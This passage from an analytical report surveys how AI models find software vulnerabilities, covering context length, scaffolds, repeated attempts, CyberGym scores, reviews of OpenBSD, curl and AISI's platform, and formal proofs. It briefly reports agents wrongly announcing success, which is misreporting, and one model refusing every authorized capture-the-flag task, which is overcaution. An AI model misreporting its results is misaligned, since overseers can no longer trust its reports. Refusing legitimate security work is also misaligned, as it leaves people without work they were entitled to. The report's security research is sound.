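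Reviewing each function separately removes this competition but produces more false alarms. If the model reports every function that looks at least as bad as the flawed one, it flags about four of the 400 sound functions as well, so someone has to check about five reports instead of one.

### One flaw in two sizes of input

Heelan's test from May 2025 remains useful because it compared two amounts of code while keeping the flaw, model and number of runs the same. The flaw was in ksmbd, the kernel's file-sharing server. When a user logs in, one function can free the memory holding the user's record even though other code may still use it. Heelan had found the flaw by hand.

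Heelan's smaller input, at 27,000 tokens, contained the login command, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives and directs requests. The larger input, at 100,000 tokens, covered every command. The model had no tools. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs with the smaller input and in 1 of 100 with the larger one.

If the true success rate were the same for both inputs, a gap at least this large would appear about 3.5 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The result is nearly the same if the smaller input is counted as having 102 runs, the total of its published outcomes. So the larger input probably made the flaw harder to find. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the data are compatible with true rates of 4 to 15 percent for the smaller input and up to 5 percent for the larger.

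However, the runs with the larger input produced a report of a similar, previously unknown flaw in the command that logs a user off. Two connections can share one session, and one of them can release the user's record while the other is still using it. Heelan estimated that there was about one useful report for every 50 useless ones.

The smaller input covered a different command, so o3 could not have found the new flaw there. o3 succeeded with the larger input at least partly because it had more code to search. Reviewing the commands one at a time would also have covered the logoff command, and might have required less reading. At the measured rates, o3 read about 340,000 tokens of code per discovery of the known flaw with the smaller input, and 10 million with the larger. Splitting the server into pieces the size of the smaller input would therefore require less reading if there were fewer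 than about 30 pieces. This estimate is rough because the rate for the larger input is based on a single success.

### Older models and long files

Other early studies found the same problem in only some models. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Vulnerability Detection Under Variable Context Windows* (Lin and Mohaisen, 2025) tested ten models on Java code of different lengths. Length significantly affected the performance of some models, but GPT-4, Mistral and Mixtral were robust to it. A literature review, *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), cites a study in which longer code led to more false alarms from Llama models and fewer from DeepSeek models.

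Lin and Mohaisen's *From Large to Mammoth* reports that larger context windows consistently improved detection, but its open models had windows of between 2,048 and 32,768 tokens. At Heelan's rate, the smallest holds fewer than 250 lines, less than many single files. A larger window helps if the code would otherwise not fit, which is compatible with a model doing worse as more code goes into the same window.

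Sovrano and colleagues also tested whether a flaw's position matters by moving the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different sizes. The six models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, tended to miss flaws near the end of long files. Splitting the files into smaller chunks increased recall, the share of flaws that the models found, by more than 37 percent on average. This worked because each flaw in the study lay within a single file. Putting the copy routine and the code that misuses it in separate chunks would remove the evidence of that flaw, since a model needs to see both to find it.

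### Long inputs in newer models

These models are now two or more generations old, and newer ones handle long inputs much better. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The table shows their combined score for finding facts in a long text, adding up scattered information and following chains of links. The first score averages results for lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and the second for lengths up to 1 million. Longer inputs count for more, so about half of the second score comes from lengths above 512,000 tokens.

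| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1 | 46.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 58.7 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 65.4 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.4 | 66.3 | 23% |

The GPT models barely improved on shorter inputs, but their loss on longer inputs fell by almost two thirds between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Part of Opus 4.5's loss may come from its smaller context window, since Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model's window. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.5, so the losses may be even smaller for models from autumn 2026.

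Most models' scores fell less on answering questions about large code repositories and fixing bugs in them than on finding facts in ordinary text. GPT-5.2's fact-finding score fell from 88 to 47, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85 to 50. Across the 26 models, fact-finding scores had almost no correlation with the code score at 128,000 tokens. The popular tests in which a model has to find a sentence hidden in a long document are therefore a poor guide to how well it reads code.

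The code tests are still easier than a security review in one respect, because the question tells the model what to look for. Task difficulty matters as much as context length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of misleading content, though it tests models on writing secure code, not reviewing it. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code changed the rate of insecure results by at most 0.9 percentage points. Placing the example of a safeguard in the middle of the input worsened results by 0.6 points at 4,000 tokens and 5.9 points at 64,000. When one retrieval method collected more than 8,000 tokens, the share of inputs containing an insecure example rose from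 41 to 90 percent, and the generated code became less secure. Extra code seems to do the most harm when it resembles the code relevant to the task, and most of the code in a real program resembles the rest of the program.

Lira and colleagues gave four small models a vulnerable function by itself, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. For C code, adding these functions roughly doubled the prompt from 2,400 tokens. On functions tested both ways, GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74 percent as vulnerable by themselves and 54 percent with the functions they call. GPT-5 Mini's rate fell from 88 to 77 percent with the callers included. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change and stayed above 90 percent.

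The experiment can't show that the two GPT models got confused, because every function they were tested on was vulnerable. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100 percent. A model that became more careful after seeing how the callers use a function would score lower, even if it also raised fewer false alarms about safe code. The flaws were also public, so some models may have recognised them from training. Systems that have to find flaws in whole programs provide better evidence.

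### Putting everything into the prompt

The simplest approach is to load the whole program, so that no earlier step can leave out code that calls a function incorrectly. The model can also connect two pieces of code that nobody suspected were related. At Fable 5.2's prices, input for a hundred reviews of the same million tokens of code would cost about $28 with caching, compared with $800 without it.

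The approach stops working at around 120,000 lines, and its measured error rates are high. Heelan's 1 success in 100 with the larger input is the clearest result, but it comes from an early 2025 model that had no means of testing the flaws it reported. The smaller losses in ATLAS suggest that current models would do better. None of the 2026 studies discussed here tests this by loading a whole codebase into a current model and comparing the result with other methods on the same flaws.

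### Choosing the pieces in advance

A program can instead select the code before the model sees any of it. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this. The system splits a codebase into functions, works out which functions call which, and keeps only the functions that outside input can reach, such as those that handle web requests. The model receives each remaining function together with the functions it calls, normally down to three levels.

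In the copy routine example, this works if the system starts from the callers, because the piece built around the faulty caller includes the copy routine, making the missing check visible. A piece built around the copy routine would not include the callers. OpenAnt partly compensates with an agent that can search the code for callers and trace how data reaches a function.

Korda and Evron ran the system on eight open-source projects:

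| Stage | Functions or findings left |
|---|---|
| All functions | 64,132 |
| Reachable from outside input | 2,281 |
| Exposed to attack, according to an agent | 586 |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 376 |
| Still plausible after a model tried to plan an attack | 190 |
| Reproduced by running an automatic test | 144 |

The whole process cost $1,461, or about $10 per reproduced flaw. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost around $23,700 without the first filter. Half of the flagged findings failed the planning stage, and the tests reproduced about three quarters of the rest. Most of the 46 findings that the tests didn't reproduce were inconclusive or failed because of errors in the test, so they aren't necessarily false alarms.

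Nobody knows how many flaws the system missed. The first filter discards more than 96 percent of functions, and no later stage can recover the flaws in them. In Rails, a framework for building web applications, it kept only 89 of 13,818 functions. Discarding so many is risky in a framework or library, because outside input may arrive through applications that the system never sees. Korda and Evron also exclude several kinds of flaw from the system's scope, including missing resource limits and flaws that arise only when several subsystems interact. Flaws of the second kind are among those that showing the model more code should help most to find.

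Mercury's *Beyond agentic security scanning* (2026) makes a stronger case for giving a model fixed pieces of code. The financial technology company wanted to know whether users could access other people's data by changing an ID in a web request. For each type of request, its engineers used information from the compiler to collect all of the company's own code that the request could reach, then removed parts that rarely affect security, such as logging. The median piece had 18,572 tokens, and 99 percent had no more than 214,297. A model read each piece once and answered one question, without using tools.

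The argument for giving the model fixed pieces of code is that it removes two problems with letting an agent choose what to read. The agent may stop reading too early. If it sees an ID reach the database but never opens the function that checks permissions, it reports a flaw that isn't there. It may also read different files on each run, so engineers can't tell whether a new prompt worked better or the agent happened to find more useful files.

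The model flagged 13.6 percent of more than 1,200 request types, and about half of those were security problems or code that Mercury was willing to change. That is roughly 80 useful findings for $179. Most of the false alarms came from poor reasoning or misunderstanding how the business works, and few came from missing code. This supports Mercury's claim that its pieces were complete enough. But the company did not publish an agent's results on the same requests or measure how many flaws the model missed. The model was also answering a narrow question about one kind of flaw, which is easier than a general review.

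### Letting an agent search

An agent that searches as it works can follow leads that nobody anticipated. *Code-Augur* reports that its agents, which had million-token windows, never reached the 800,000 tokens at which compaction would have begun, even on Wireshark. The system gives each subagent only the code that its task requires.

*VulContextBench* measures how well such searches work. In each test, a model received one of the 111 flawed changes and a copy of the repository, which it explored with a simple scaffold that was the same for all seven models. On average, the models opened 73 to 92 percent of the relevant code, and 9 to 21 percent of what they opened was relevant, so they read roughly 5 to 11 lines for each relevant one. Loading a whole 100,000-line program to show a model the same 120 relevant lines would mean more than 800 lines for each relevant one.

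Finding the code did not guarantee a correct judgement:

| Model | Relevant code opened | Relevant code cited as evidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 36% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 14% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91% | 32% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 34% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86% | 13% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 9% | 17% |

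GPT-5.5 opened the smallest amount of relevant code yet was right most often, while Kimi K3 opened the most and was right only 56 percent of the time. Gemini's results suggest that an agent may use code without citing it, so a low citation rate doesn't prove that the agent overlooked anything. But the agents had the most trouble with the code that matters for flaws that span functions. They cited and correctly labelled 41 percent of the code that introduced the flaw, but only 12 percent of the definitions elsewhere that the changed code depended on.

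These models would gain little from seeing more code, because they already had most of what they needed and failed to recognize why it mattered. The verdicts could not include false alarms, since every change in the benchmark introduced a flaw. As with Lira and colleagues' functions, a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have earned a perfect score.

### A map up front or on demand

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, come closest to a direct comparison between giving an agent information in advance and letting it look the information up. They tested models on finding flaws in a production system that passes requests to AI models. The flaws were not public when the tests began. A quick scan first selected about 150 files that might contain flaws. Agents then investigated these files, and each model reviewed its own findings before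 further checks confirmed or rejected them.

In one condition, the agents received a map of the code with their instructions. It showed which functions call which, where outside input enters and which operations could be dangerous. In another, they received only a small part of the map and a tool for looking up more. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run and, in brackets, the share of reports that the checks did not confirm.

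| Model | Detailed prompt, no map | Map up front | Map on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 (6.5%) | 91.0 (7.8%) | 77.5 (8.1%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 91.5 (11.2%) | 73.5 (18.8%) | 71.0 (14.7%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 (28.4%) | 40.5 (15.8%) | 35.0 (13.7%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 (20.8%) | 23.0 (19.3%) | 17.0 (15.8%) |

All four models found more flaws when given the map up front than when they could request it on demand, though for three of them a larger share of reports was also unconfirmed. This is only weak evidence for supplying the information in advance, because each figure is an average of two runs and results could shift by a third from one run to the next. If the two methods were equally good, all four models would still do better with the same one about one time in eight. The up-front map also labelled inputs and dangerous operations, so the agents that received it had more information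 as well as earlier access.

It is less clear whether a map helps at all. Composer-2.5 and GLM-5.1 found far more flaws without one, but those runs cost three to five times as much, so the agents may have done more work in them. The costs, however, combine actual charges with estimates. For GPT-5.5 and Gemma, whose costs with and without the map were closer, providing it up front made little difference. Giving GPT-5.5 general documentation and configuration files instead didn't help either, with 84.0 confirmed flaws.

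Galea Curmi and Wilde's headline result is much more favourable to added context, but it also reflects a more detailed prompt. Compared with a minimal prompt, the detailed prompt plus a map built by the code-analysis tool CodeQL raised a score that weights flaws by severity by 86 percent for Gemma and 2 percent for GPT-5.5. Compared with the detailed prompt alone, adding the map raised the number of confirmed flaws only for Gemma, from 21.0 to 25.5, and lowered it for the other three models, as the researchers acknowledge.

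A second test used 21 files from C and C++ projects, each file containing a flaw that was already public. With the CodeQL map, each of the four models found one or two more flaws, which raised their combined total from 43 to 49 out of a possible 84.

For GPT-5.5, the best map added about 5 percent to the number of confirmed flaws, well within the variation between runs. Running a review a second time added more. Across 24 combinations of model and scaffold, an average run found between 68 and 91 percent of the flaws that the same combination found in two runs, so the second run added between 10 and 47 percent. This roughly doubled the cost, but nobody had to decide in advance which code mattered.

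## Security work on real software: benchmarks and field reports

A second review of the same code often finds flaws that the first one missed. With CyberGym, a benchmark built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source projects, researchers can measure the value of repeated attempts on a much larger scale.

### How a CyberGym task works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes its software flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and recording the ones that make it crash. Developers had already fixed every flaw in the benchmark.

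In the main task, called level 1, an agent receives a program's source code from before a flaw was fixed and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The agent must create an input that triggers the flaw. It can test an input on a working copy of the program, see whether the program crashes, and revise the input. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

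The programs include sanitizers, which stop a program when it misuses memory, so the agent has a reliable way to check whether an input works. It also gets a description of the flaw, which indicates roughly where to start looking. The hard part is working out what kind of input will reach the flaw. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, or about 3.2 million tokens at the rate Heelan measured. That is more than three times a million-token context window, so the agent has to search the code. GPT-4.1 solved 9.4 percent of tasks with the description and 3.5 percent without it.

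### More steps and more attempts

Wang and colleagues limited each run to 100 steps, which cost about $2 per task. With reasoning switched off or set to minimal, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 17.9 percent.

On a random sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning to 22.0 percent with high reasoning, under the same step limit. Three other models improved only modestly with more reasoning.

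The effect of allowing more than 100 steps is less clear. Most of Sonnet 4's successes came between steps 20 and 80, and nearly half of its runs reached the last 20 steps without succeeding. Wang and colleagues conclude that 100 steps are enough for most of the problems an agent can solve. But their data stop at step 100, so it is unknown how many of the unfinished runs would have succeeded later. The benefit of more steps may depend on the model, since newer agents gained more from extra tokens in AISI's budget experiments.

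Many runs also failed for reasons that a higher limit would not fix. With GPT-4.1, about 30 percent of runs ended early because the agent gave up or wrongly announced success. In about 20 percent, the agent wrote out a very long input character by character, which often exceeded the output limit and caused an error.

More attempts made a much larger difference. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28.9 percent of tasks with one attempt costing at most $2. With 30 attempts, which cost about $45 per task, it solved 66.7 percent. The share of projects in which it found a previously unknown flaw rose from 5 percent to over 33 percent.

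If every task had had the same 28.9 percent chance of success, 30 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The actual result was lower because the tasks differ widely in difficulty. If failures follow the power law from the theory section, the results for one and 30 attempts imply that ten times as many attempts would remove about 40 percent of the remaining failures, so Sonnet 4.5 would solve about 80 percent of tasks with 300 attempts. This is a rough extrapolation, because any two points fit a power law.

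### What drove the rise in scores

*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that the best systems solved about 20 percent of CyberGym tasks when the benchmark launched in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1 percent in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90 percent.

Each comparison in the table keeps at least one factor fixed. Both scores in the last row come from *CyberGym Benchmark*, a collection of published results on ai-era.pages.dev.

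| Kept the same | Changed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, about $2 per attempt | Best of four scaffolds → success with any of the four | under 10% → 18.4% |
| GPT-5, 100 steps | Minimal → high reasoning effort | 7.7% → 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 attempt → 30 attempts | 28.9% → 66.7% |
| $2 limit, one attempt | Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% → 28.9% |
| One attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | 66.6% → 83.1% |

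The largest gain came from giving the same model more attempts. But repeated attempts can't explain the rise to 83.1 percent, because that score is for one attempt per task. Opus 4.6 did as well in one attempt as Sonnet 4.5 did in 30.

Newer models probably account for most of the rise, but longer attempts may have contributed, since the amount of computation in a single attempt can vary. In its 2025 tests, Anthropic exempted Claude Opus 4.1 from the $2 limit because the model cost more to run.

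The scaffold seems to matter less on this benchmark. Four scaffolds had similar success rates with GPT-4.1, even though one limited the model's input to 6,000 tokens. They solved different tasks, so together they solved nearly twice as many as the best one alone. But the combined total comes from four attempts at each task instead of one, and four attempts with the same scaffold might have done as well.

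Microsoft's MDASH system scored 88.45 percent, about five points above Mythos Preview, and ai-era.pages.dev credits MDASH's scaffold. But MDASH combines several models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. Differences in test conditions can also produce a five-point gap. Opus 4.6's published score is 66.6 percent, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses 74 percent for the same model, based on a later note from Anthropic.

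Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, makes the opposite claim in *3.5x more true positives*, that the scaffold matters more than the model version. Semgrep has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the two findings could both be right. Semgrep's scaffold selects the code that the model examines, while CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, which already narrows the search considerably.

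CyberGym also can't show whether agents are better than conventional fuzzing, because a fuzzer had already found every flaw in the benchmark. An agent that can run commands could start a fuzzer itself, and readers couldn't tell from the score how it found the successful input.

### The limits of a nearly solved benchmark

Small differences between the top scores mean little. Epoch AI found that about 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw. depthfirst lists other causes of apparent failure, such as an input that triggers a different flaw or a description that doesn't match the fix.

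The agents might also remember the flaws from training. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of four models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7 percent on the earlier flaws to 5.6 percent on the later ones, but that could easily be due to chance. This check won't work for recent models trained on data from after April 2025, because the benchmark contains no flaws newer than that.

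*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a harder successor from the same research group, has 920 flaws from 139 projects. Agents must find a flaw, prove it with an input that triggers it, and repair the code. The median project has 613,227 lines of code, or about 5 million tokens.

### Attack exercises and incident investigations

Security work includes investigating incidents as well as reproducing flaws. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues reported that extra spending improved capture-the-flag results more than it improved investigations. Besides the tests of DeepSeek v4 Flash described earlier, they replayed the finished runs of several models, counting a success only if the agent had spent no more than $0.80, and compared the results with those under the full $2.10 limit.

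| Model | Capture-the-flag score at $0.80 | Gain at $2.10 (points) | Investigation score at $0.80 | Gain at $2.10 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | +18.8 | 91.3% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | +10.3 | 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | +2.6 | 74.1% | +6.9 |

They attribute this to how the extra money is used. In a capture-the-flag task, it pays for more exploration, more commands and more chances to recover from a false start. In an investigation, it often pays for further searches after the agent has missed the important field in the logs or failed to check its answer. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9 percent with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0 percent with 4,450.

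How easily an agent can check its answer may also matter. An agent can usually tell when it has captured a flag because flags have a recognisable format, but a wrong address from a log looks much like the right one. Guessing wrong in the investigation also revealed a hint, which reduced the points still available.

Still, the table supports the general claim less well than the headline suggests. GPT-5.5 gained more on investigations than on capture-the-flag tasks. Both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained most where they started lowest, so their starting scores could explain the results, rather than any difference between attack and defence.

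DeepSeek v4 Flash provides better evidence because it started at similar levels on both tasks and improved on only one. But in the earlier test that doubled its spending limit for investigations, 14 of 93 runs hit a separate limit of 250 messages, so more money couldn't help them. The tiny gain in that test is also uncertain, with a range from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

Refusals changed some scores far more than budgets did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 capture-the-flag attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4 percent in one set of runs and 87.2 percent in another, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account.

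### Reviews of live software

Benchmarks use known flaws, while reviews of live software test whether models can find unknown ones and how much work the models leave for people.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a campaign at Anthropic that covered many open-source projects, including the operating system OpenBSD and the video library FFmpeg. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, wrote about a Mythos scan of curl on the blog daniel.haxx.se (2026). AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports on a two-week test of the institute's own research platform.

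| Review | Amount of work | Model cost | Findings | False alarms | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | about 1,000 runs | under $20,000 | one critical flaw, several dozen other findings | no figure published | contractors check the most serious reports |
| FFmpeg | several hundred runs | about $10,000 | several important flaws, three fixed by April | none so far | contractors check the most serious reports |
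| curl | one scan of 178,000 lines | unknown | one minor flaw, about 20 other bugs | three of five reported security flaws | several hours by curl's security team |
| AISI's platform | three methods over two weeks | under £1,000 | several real weaknesses, some critical | many in the source review, no count | experienced engineers, for whom the source review took longest |

### Anthropic's campaign

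Anthropic's agents worked in Claude Code, with the source code and a running copy of the program that they could use to check suspected flaws. A model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Each agent then focused on a different file, starting with the highest-rated files. Its one-paragraph prompt essentially asked it to find a security flaw. At the end, another agent read each report and filtered out those that were wrong or unimportant.

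Most of the computation therefore went into parallel runs. The OpenBSD runs cost less than $20 each on average, and an agent could spend a whole run on one file and the code connected to it.

Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because a sanitizer can confirm them, which is why they had seen no false alarms in FFmpeg. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 reports of flaws that Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser, and all of the flaws were real.

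Results are less complete for the campaign as a whole. Contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases, and to within one level in 98 percent. An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, objects that this doesn't reveal how often the model wrongly flagged code as vulnerable. The percentages measure agreement about severity, and the contractors saw only reports that had passed the earlier filters.

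As part of the campaign, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, once each on about 7,000 entry points, the places where a test program passes data into software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity grades, about twice as many as either older model. It also reached the highest grade ten times, which neither older model did.

This comparison fixes the number of runs but not their length, so part of the difference could come from extra computation. Several crashes can also share a cause. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 search 431 projects without descriptions, it caused 56 crashes, which they traced to 22 distinct new flaws.

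### The scan of curl

Someone with access to Mythos ran the scan of curl and sent Stenberg a report. Subagents read files in parallel, and the main session checked each suspected flaw against the source code. At Heelan's ratio of tokens to lines, the 178,000 lines of code come to about 1.5 million tokens.

The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs not classed as security flaws, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

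The three false alarms in curl are easy to explain by comparison with FFmpeg. None of the flaws reported in curl was a memory error, so there was no crash to confirm them. A reviewer had to know what curl guarantees its users to recognise the false alarms.

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws than earlier tools, and concluded that the excitement was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledges that those fixes had removed the easier bugs before Mythos scanned the code. Researchers reported more suspected problems while Stenberg was drafting the post, so one scan may not have found everything AI tools could find. Stenberg wants to repeat the scans until they find no new problems.

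### AISI's platform

AISI tried three methods on a copy of its platform that held no real data. A coding agent reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent explored the running system, and a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action.

The source review produced the most reports rated high or critical, but an engineer who knew the platform found many of them exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate design choices or problems that code elsewhere already prevented. The source review was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time.

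The other two methods both found a serious weakness involving five separate steps that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. One model found it for less than £150. Findings from these methods were easier to verify, because an agent that reaches protected data has shown that the weakness is real, whereas a report based on source code still needs checking.

Logic bugs, in which software breaks its own rules without crashing, are a general problem for automated review. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find them. The simplest methods worked best, so a more elaborate procedure does not necessarily make up for the lack of a good verifier.

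### Cheaper models on the same flaws

If cheaper models can find the same flaws, Anthropic's results may be due more to the size of the campaign than to Mythos Preview. Two security companies tested that possibility and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company AISLE gave small open models the isolated code behind flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

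Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models an entire file and a simple request to find the flaw in it. Each model ran eight times on each of two flaws, one in OpenBSD and one in FreeBSD, for a total of 40 runs per flaw. The model's main finding named the correct function in only one OpenBSD run and two FreeBSD runs. In 36 OpenBSD runs and 35 FreeBSD runs, the main finding was something else, which a reviewer who didn't know the answer would also have had to check.

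The results improved a lot when Semgrep gave the models only the function that contained the flaw. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the nature of the flaw in every run. On OpenBSD, however, Opus 4.6 identified all three parts of the problem in one of eight runs, and Gemini missed the flaw every time.

AISLE tested whether models could recognise a flaw in code that someone had already selected. Semgrep's whole-file test also required models to locate the flaw within the file. Most of the computation in a large campaign goes into that kind of search, so AISLE's result doesn't show that a small model could have carried out Anthropic's campaign at the same price.

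Semgrep's result also doesn't rule out that cheaper models can find the flaws. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per run would fail all eight runs about two-thirds of the time. Semgrep gave its models a simple prompt about a file, while Anthropic's agents could test their ideas on the running program. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview, so nobody knows how it would have done under the same conditions.

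A later Semgrep benchmark, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, did include Mythos. It covers flaws that let users reach other people's data by changing an ID, the same kind that Mercury looked for. According to Plushcap's summary of the post, Mythos found 20 of 144 confirmed flaws in four codebases, and 80 percent of its reports were correct. An open-weight model found more flaws with a smaller share of false alarms, for $4.29 per run.

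Semgrep acknowledges that the conditions were not equal. Mythos ran in Claude Security, an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Its answers were judged by a model, while those of the other systems were judged using fixed rules. Semgrep also has no figure for what the Mythos scan cost, so the benchmark can't show which model finds more flaws for the same money.

### What a single long campaign can't show

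None of the reports on OpenBSD, FFmpeg, curl or AISI's platform includes a shorter run of the same review for comparison. They show that the work done was enough to find the flaws, but not how much was necessary.

Suppose two campaigns each find 40 flaws in 1,000 runs. The first finds 35 of them in its first 100 runs, while the second finds only 4. The last 900 runs then add 5 flaws in the first campaign and 36 in the second, a difference the final totals don't show. Companies could show it without any extra runs by publishing how many tokens they had used when each confirmed flaw first appeared. McFadyen and colleagues built their budget curves from records of this kind.

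The order of the runs would still matter because Anthropic's agents began with the most promising files. Later runs should find fewer flaws even if searching any one file for longer would be just as productive as before.

The cost of the successful run can also be misleading. Anthropic found a critical OpenBSD flaw in a run that cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, 100 runs would find it about 10 percent of the time, and 1,000 runs about 63 percent.

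Industry-wide figures have the same problem. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 organisations, mostly companies with access to Mythos Preview. The number was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, enough for 5,000 campaigns the size of the OpenBSD one.

Epoch AI therefore can't tell how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thinks the advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That would still be valuable, because people at curl and AISI spent more effort checking reports than producing them.

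### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof can show that a program doesn't fail on any input, unlike a crash, which shows that it fails on one. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying software mathematically, used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work has usually taken experts years.

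The researchers started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that each pass an input to the library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic step turned each test into a mathematical statement. Claude then had to prove that the compiled program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

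According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the finished proofs run to about 180 million lines. They cover 239 test programs, an average of about 750,000 lines each. At ten tokens per line, the text alone would come to 1.8 billion tokens, 18 times the largest budget AISI allowed for a single run. The actual number of tokens could be lower if scripts generated much of the text, or higher because of failed attempts.

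Nobody has to read all those lines, because the proof checker, Rocq, rejects any proof with an invalid step. So an agent can make any number of attempts without raising the risk of accepting an incorrect proof. In the theory section's formula for a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, the error rate *f* is practically zero. People still have to check that the statements being proved describe the property they care about, but these statements are much shorter than the proofs.

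The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. An agent can't prove that a program never crashes if some input crashes it, so a proof attempt that keeps failing can lead the agent to a real bug.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantees. They apply only to the chosen test programs and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't cover parts of a library that the tests never call. A program that never crashes can still have a flaw that gives one user access to another's data, like the five-step weakness in AISI's platform.

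## Trend lines: how the budget changes the measured pace of progress

Trend lines compare many models, usually using a single time horizon for each. The token budget can change a line's slope as well as its height, so it affects estimates of how fast AI is improving.

### Fitting a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at its figures. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then makes six independent runs at every task, up to a limit on tokens and time. To the results METR fits a logistic curve, a falling S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

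*S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

At *t* = *h* this equals one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The parameter *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which success equals *p* gives the formula that METR (2026) uses in a note on its modelling assumptions:

*t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)*

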